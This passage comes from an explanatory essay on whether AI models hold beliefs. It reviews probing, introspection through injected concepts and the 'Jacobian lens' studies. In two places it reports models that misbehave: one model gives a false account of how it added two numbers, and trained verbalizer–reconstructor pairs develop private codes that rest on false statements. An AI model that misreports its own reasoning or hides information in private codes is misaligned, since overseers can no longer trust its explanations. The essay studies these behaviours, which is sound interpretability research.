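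This method draws finer distinctions than a probe for birds. It also doesn't seem to depend on silent speech, because it still worked without data from the brain's main language areas. But the words came from the captions. All six participants were Japanese and not native English speakers, so the results don't show that they were thinking in the English phrases the program produced. If two captions suited every video equally well, the decoder couldn't tell which was closer to how a viewer thought of the scene.

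Suppose someone trained a similar decoder on the brain activity of dogs, using captions written by people. When a dog watched a film of Malcolm's chase, the decoder might produce "A cat runs up an oak tree." If it did so reliably, and produced something else when the cat ran up a maple, the dog's brain would carry information that separated the two scenes. That wouldn't show that the dog thought of the tree as an oak, because the word "oak" came from the people who wrote the captions. A better test would be to see whether anything in the dog's brain or behaviour distinguishes two trees that people call by different names.

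### A log of attitudes

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious tool, a thought log that would record an AI system's propositional attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log must record attitudes as well as contents, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from wanting one to happen. He would also like the log to show the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

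A complete log may be impossible, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Paris is in Italy, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or the most important ones, or those that answer a particular query. The methods he reviews each lack something a log would need:

| Method | Main obstacle |
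|---|---|
| Locating and editing single facts | Researchers must choose each fact in advance, and the edits are fragile |
| Probes | They need known answers and usually a separate probe for each proposition |
| Sparse autoencoders | They find concepts more readily than whole propositions |
| Reasoning that a model writes out | It may be incomplete or misrepresent how the model reached its answer |

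Most of them were also designed to find something like belief, and it isn't clear how to extend them to goals or degrees of confidence.

One method he discusses makes some progress toward identifying whole propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had linked with which country. With all three, they could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, and distinguish a story in which Greg lives in Italy and Maria in France from one in which Greg lives in France and Maria in Italy, although the same concepts are active in both. But the researchers must still decide beforehand to look for people and countries.

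Content may also depend on things outside the system. If externalists are right, a system trained on texts from a planet whose rivers held a different clear liquid would not mean water by "water", even if its activations matched those of a system trained on Earth. Chalmers answers that the log can take the surroundings into account, or use a description that depends less on them, such as "the clear liquid around here". The second option is practical, but anyone who believes in Fregean senses will object that it changes the content the log was supposed to record.

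There is also no complete theory of which physical or computational facts give a state its content. Chalmers thinks partial theories may be enough for some systems, and expects the work to take decades. Even then, Lewis's suggested format for log entries has a blank for a sentence, and whoever fills it in must choose between "that oak" and "the oldest tree in sight". To avoid claiming too much, they could list all the sentences that fit the evidence equally well, and the tests that failed to separate them.

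### Concepts without words

Chalmers allows that a system could have attitudes to propositions that neither our language nor its own can express, and says we may need new notation for them. We might need such notation even for human perception, since a "that" clause seems unable to capture an exact shade of red.

When we lack a word for something a model represents, we can often supply one. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. They hadn't needed this idea to describe the board, but they could say what it was as soon as they found it. Another feature might respond to thousands of texts that have nothing in common that we can name. Researchers could still call it "feature 4,112", but that name would only identify the feature, not describe what it represents.

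Tools that answer in English are poorly suited to finding such concepts. An oracle would give the nearest English phrase and sound as definite as usual. A natural language autoencoder could in principle invent a term, if the verbalizer used an odd expression whenever the feature was active and the reconstructor learned to respond to it. But the penalty that keeps its descriptions readable also discourages this.

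The penalty is justified because verbalizers and reconstructors that train together can develop private codes, in which the reconstruction depends on false statements. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial test where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. A reader might not be able to tell a private code from a useful new term, since both help the reconstructor but make no ordinary sense.

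Researchers could tell them apart by trying to learn the term. They could collect texts in which it appears, then predict where it will appear next and how the model's behaviour will change when they strengthen or remove the feature. If their predictions succeed, they have begun to understand the concept, even if they can't translate it. We understand Jacob Beck's rat in much the same way, through a rule that predicts its mistakes.

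## What do internal states show that answers leave out?

When a reading of a model's activations disagrees with its answer, the answer may not reflect what the model believes. But the activations may also contain information that no belief draws on, like the age recorded in a tree's rings. And if the model was explaining how it reached an answer, the explanation may be wrong.

### Answers that a model never gives

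*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models know more facts than they express. It used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels. For each question, the model gave its most likely answer and then another 1,000 answers with some randomness. A separate language model marked these right or wrong by comparing them with a database. The researchers added the database's answer if it was missing from the list, as it was for 64 per cent of the questions.

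They defined knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculated

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Some scores came from the model's outward behaviour, such as the probability that it would write the answer or the probability that it would respond "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions and applied to the model's activations after it had processed a question and an answer together.

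For example, the researchers asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The list contained two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. These are the scores for four of the answers, with K calculated from all six:

| Score | "Volvo Buses" (right) | "Volvo" (right) | "BMW" (wrong) | "BMW Group" (wrong) | K |
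|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing it | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 0.001 | 3/8 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 8/8 |

The probe did better than every outward score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best outward score's, though the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. For 7.2 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never given the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

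Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. A person in that state knows the name and recognises it when someone offers it. When the researchers offered Gemma "Volvo Buses", it gave "True" a probability of 98 per cent, but it did the same for "BMW Group", so it did not recognise the name as such a person would. The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was also below 0.5, the usual threshold for "true". The activations ranked the right answer above the wrong ones, which is weaker than believing that Volvo Buses makes the B58.

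In most of these cases, the models seem to have had information they failed to use when answering. "Belief" fits better when a model can't produce an answer but reliably accepts it and rejects the alternatives. This may be more common in Llama, since its gap was small largely because asking "True or false?" worked well. In such cases, though, the right question would reveal the belief without a probe.

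The researchers, rather than the models themselves, used this information to improve accuracy. When they used the probe to choose among each model's 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, and it reached 32 per cent when they added the missing right answers to the list.

The comparison may be flawed because the added right answers came from a database, while all the wrong answers came from the models. A probe that happened to favour names the model had not produced would score higher than it should. Its training gave it no obvious reason to favour such names, because its examples of right answers were the models' own first choices. A stricter test would also add wrong names from the database. The study did not check related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also places Paris in France.

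### Explaining a sum

Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 by estimating that the total is between 80 and 88 and separately working out that it must end in 5. Only 85 fits both. If the model then writes that it added 7 and 8, carried the 1 and added the tens, its answer is right but its explanation is wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic reported a mismatch of this kind in a model that added two numbers one way but described the method children learn at school. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, comment that the model's report had little to do with how it reached the result.

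The model's report of how it did the sum is false, but that doesn't show that it believed something else. The model may sincerely believe that it carried the 1, because it learned from many texts that explain sums this way. In that case, its words accurately express a false belief. Or it may have no belief about its method and only be producing the usual explanation. Researchers could look for a difference between these cases by asking the model to predict which sums it will get wrong. If it believes that it carries digits, it should expect more mistakes on sums with many carries.

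People also misdescribe their own minds. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with plausible causes instead of the real ones. Dehaene and Naccache mention "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose, and then explain a choice they never made. People who give such invented explanations, called confabulations, needn't be lying. Dehaene and Naccache think people can observe some of their own thinking, but mostly when it is slow and step-by-step. A woman doing long multiplication in her head can describe the steps, but she can't describe how she recognises her brother's face. She still has beliefs about her brother, so a model's mistake about how it adds is no reason to deny that it has beliefs about numbers.

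### Can a model notice a planted concept?

A model's report about its internal state is hard to check unless that state is already known. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore added the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and measured how this changed the model's reports about itself. In some conditions, models detected the added concept and identified it correctly. They also showed some ability to recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from input text.

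They often failed, however. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 flagged about 20 per cent of the injected concepts, and less sophisticated models did much worse. Lindsey was more interested in how a model noticed an injection than in how it named the concept. Adding the pattern for "lightning" may simply steer a model towards writing the word. But if the model reports an injection before naming the concept, and never reports one when nothing has been added, the report seems to depend on its internal state.

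In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Models did best when answering in their trained assistant role, which suggests that this ability comes mainly from the later stages of training. Lindsey is also an author of this study, so it supports the earlier result but is not an independent check of it.

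A "yes" from a detector like this is much more informative than a "no". Suppose researchers inject a concept in 50 out of 100 trials, and the model catches 20 per cent of the injections and never gives a false alarm. It answers "yes" 10 times, always correctly, and "no" 90 times, 40 of them wrongly. A "yes" therefore raises the probability of an injection from 50 to 100 per cent, while a "no" lowers it only to 44 per cent.

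In the missed trials, the model says a concept is absent when its activations contain it. The pattern may never have reached whatever produces the model's reports, so these trials don't show that the model secretly believes the concept is there. The successful trials are also limited evidence about belief. "Lightning" is not true or false, so a model that reports it has not reported a belief about lightning. The model may also be bad at noticing its ordinary states, just as a person who notices when a surgeon stimulates her brain may still be bad at noticing her ordinary thoughts.

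### What makes a state reportable?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes the states a model can put into words. Their method measures how a small change in an activation affects the words the model may write, either immediately or later in the text. Let h be an activation at one layer and h′ an activation at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. The researchers calculated the average effect of h on h′ across 1,000 texts:

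J = average of ∂h′/∂h.

The model already has a table of numbers, W, that turns its final activations into scores for words. Apart from a rescaling step, the new method therefore gives

scores = W × J × h.

They named this the Jacobian lens because a table of effects like J is called a Jacobian. The lens is useful because it averages effects across texts. Suppose pushing an activation in a certain direction raises the score for "lemon" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. The same push raises the score for "the" by 4 in the first text and lowers it by 4 in the second. The average effect is 2 for "lemon" and 0 for "the", so the direction generally tends to make the model say "lemon", while its effect on "the" depends on the text.

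This gives each word its own direction, and usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few word directions can rebuild. This component never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Most of the results are from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote the word. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model wrote that it had thought of rugby. To test whether any representation of a concept would have this effect, they recorded the activations that followed requests such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the remaining pattern into the parts inside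 and outside the J-space.

The part inside the J-space contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variation. But when the researchers exchanged this part, the new answer entered the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials. Exchanging the much larger part outside did so in 5 per cent, even though they scaled both changes to the same size. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the 5 per cent fell to zero. So a model can represent a concept strongly in a form that has almost no effect on what it reports.

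In a test with injected concepts, the researchers first ran the model without injecting anything. They told it that a thought might have been implanted, and began its answer for it with a claim to have detected one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. The claim about an implanted thought was false, but the model may still have been reporting a concept that was active.

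### Thoughts on the way to an answer

The lens also shows concepts that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

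These states are better candidates for belief than the information in Gekhman's study, because the model uses them to reach its answers. They are consistent with the answer "8", which only leaves out the spider. But as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, the lens can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Chalmers raised the same problem about "kill" and "humans".

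The model can also keep a concept active while writing about something else. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, the lens showed "orange" as it copied the sentence. When told to ignore a concept, it represented the concept less than when told to think about it, but more than when the concept wasn't mentioned. People similarly struggle when they try not to think of a white bear.

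### What happens without words?

To find out which tasks depend on the J-space, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and exchanged the direction for the passage's language with the one for another. One Spanish passage gave these results:

| Task | Before the exchange | After "Spanish" became "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
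| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. After the swap, the model called the passage French and reasoned as if it were, but continued it in Spanish. The French state was more like a belief because it guided both reports and inferences. The remaining Spanish information was more like a skill, since it kept the grammar right without leading the model to García Márquez. Gurnee and colleagues compare this kind of split to blindsight, in which people with damage to part of their visual field can guess where an object is while denying that they see it. But here the researchers created the conflict, since the language the model named had matched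 the language it wrote in before they intervened.

In a more natural case, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have had information about their length. But the lens showed no numbers, and an exchange meant to turn counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46, which the same exchange changed to 65.

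While the model was only continuing the text, it had information about the line's length but perhaps no belief that the line was 46 characters long. The question seems to have put this information into a form the model could report and reason with. Similarly, the model could continue a sentence with an adjective without the lens showing "adjective", but the label appeared when the researchers asked for the part of speech.

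It is hard to find out what someone already believes by asking them, because the question may prompt them to form the belief. If you ask a woman how many windows her kitchen has, she may picture the room and count three. We could say she believed this all along, since she could easily work it out, or that she formed the belief when you asked. An interpreter who hears only her answer can't distinguish these cases. With a model, we can see a difference between its activations before and after the question, but we still have to decide which state to call belief.

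Suppressing the J-space more broadly had a similarly selective effect. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, the model failed almost all the questions with an unstated step, but it judged whether a text was positive or negative nearly as well as before. Its performance on math problems fell less when it wrote out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to keep the steps in the J-space.

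They also asked models to narrate their own stream of consciousness. With part of the J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, but it used far less of the language of experience and sounded more mechanical. The same change occurred when models described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space seems to help produce the language of experience whether a model is describing itself or someone else, so the result doesn't tell us whether the models' descriptions of themselves are true. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

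### Does the workspace hold up?

The term "global workspace" in the study's title comes from a theory of the human brain that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. On this theory, many specialised processes run without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Anthropic asked Dehaene, Naccache and several other researchers to comment on its study.

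Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some of the model's representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form a single system. Some might influence arithmetic and others creative writing through separate routes, and a lens designed to detect states that affect future words would find both kinds. They also point out that the model's useful concepts need not match its vocabulary. It may have one representation for dogs, while the lens has separate directions for "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien".

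Neel Nanda, who had worked on the Othello network and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, tried the method with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but exchanging directions only weakly affected the model's reports. Some multilingual results held up, while the tests of planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because Qwen was less capable or the team made mistakes.

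The result for questions with an unstated step was ambiguous in Qwen, where swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step before it. If the directions for France and Paris are closely related, replacing "France" may partly replace "Paris" too, and the model may not have reasoned from the country to the capital. In Claude, swapping the unstated step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is good evidence against this explanation, but researchers have to repeat the check for each model.

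### Checking the readings

These studies face the label problem too. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on answers that another language model had marked. The Jacobian lens defines its directions by the words they promote, so it works best for concepts named by a single token. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate words. Some of the lens's readings make no sense to the researchers. When a lens detects no number in the activations, the number may still be there in a form that the lens misses.

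In injection experiments, researchers know which pattern they added to the model's internal state, so they can use it to test what the model says. But they still need words to establish what the pattern represents. They can be more confident in their interpretation of a pattern if it also predicts behaviour they didn't rely on to reach it. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs the model gave in its answer.

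Access also limits who can check a model's internal states. Gurnee and colleagues could examine Claude because they worked at Anthropic. Other researchers can't record Claude's activations through an ordinary conversation, although they can try the same methods on open models. Computation can be a limit too. Gekhman and colleagues could work with any open model, but they kept to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because scoring so many answers took a lot of computation. This is less of an obstacle for the lens. Nanda and his colleagues built their main version from 25 short texts, and a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight specialised chips.
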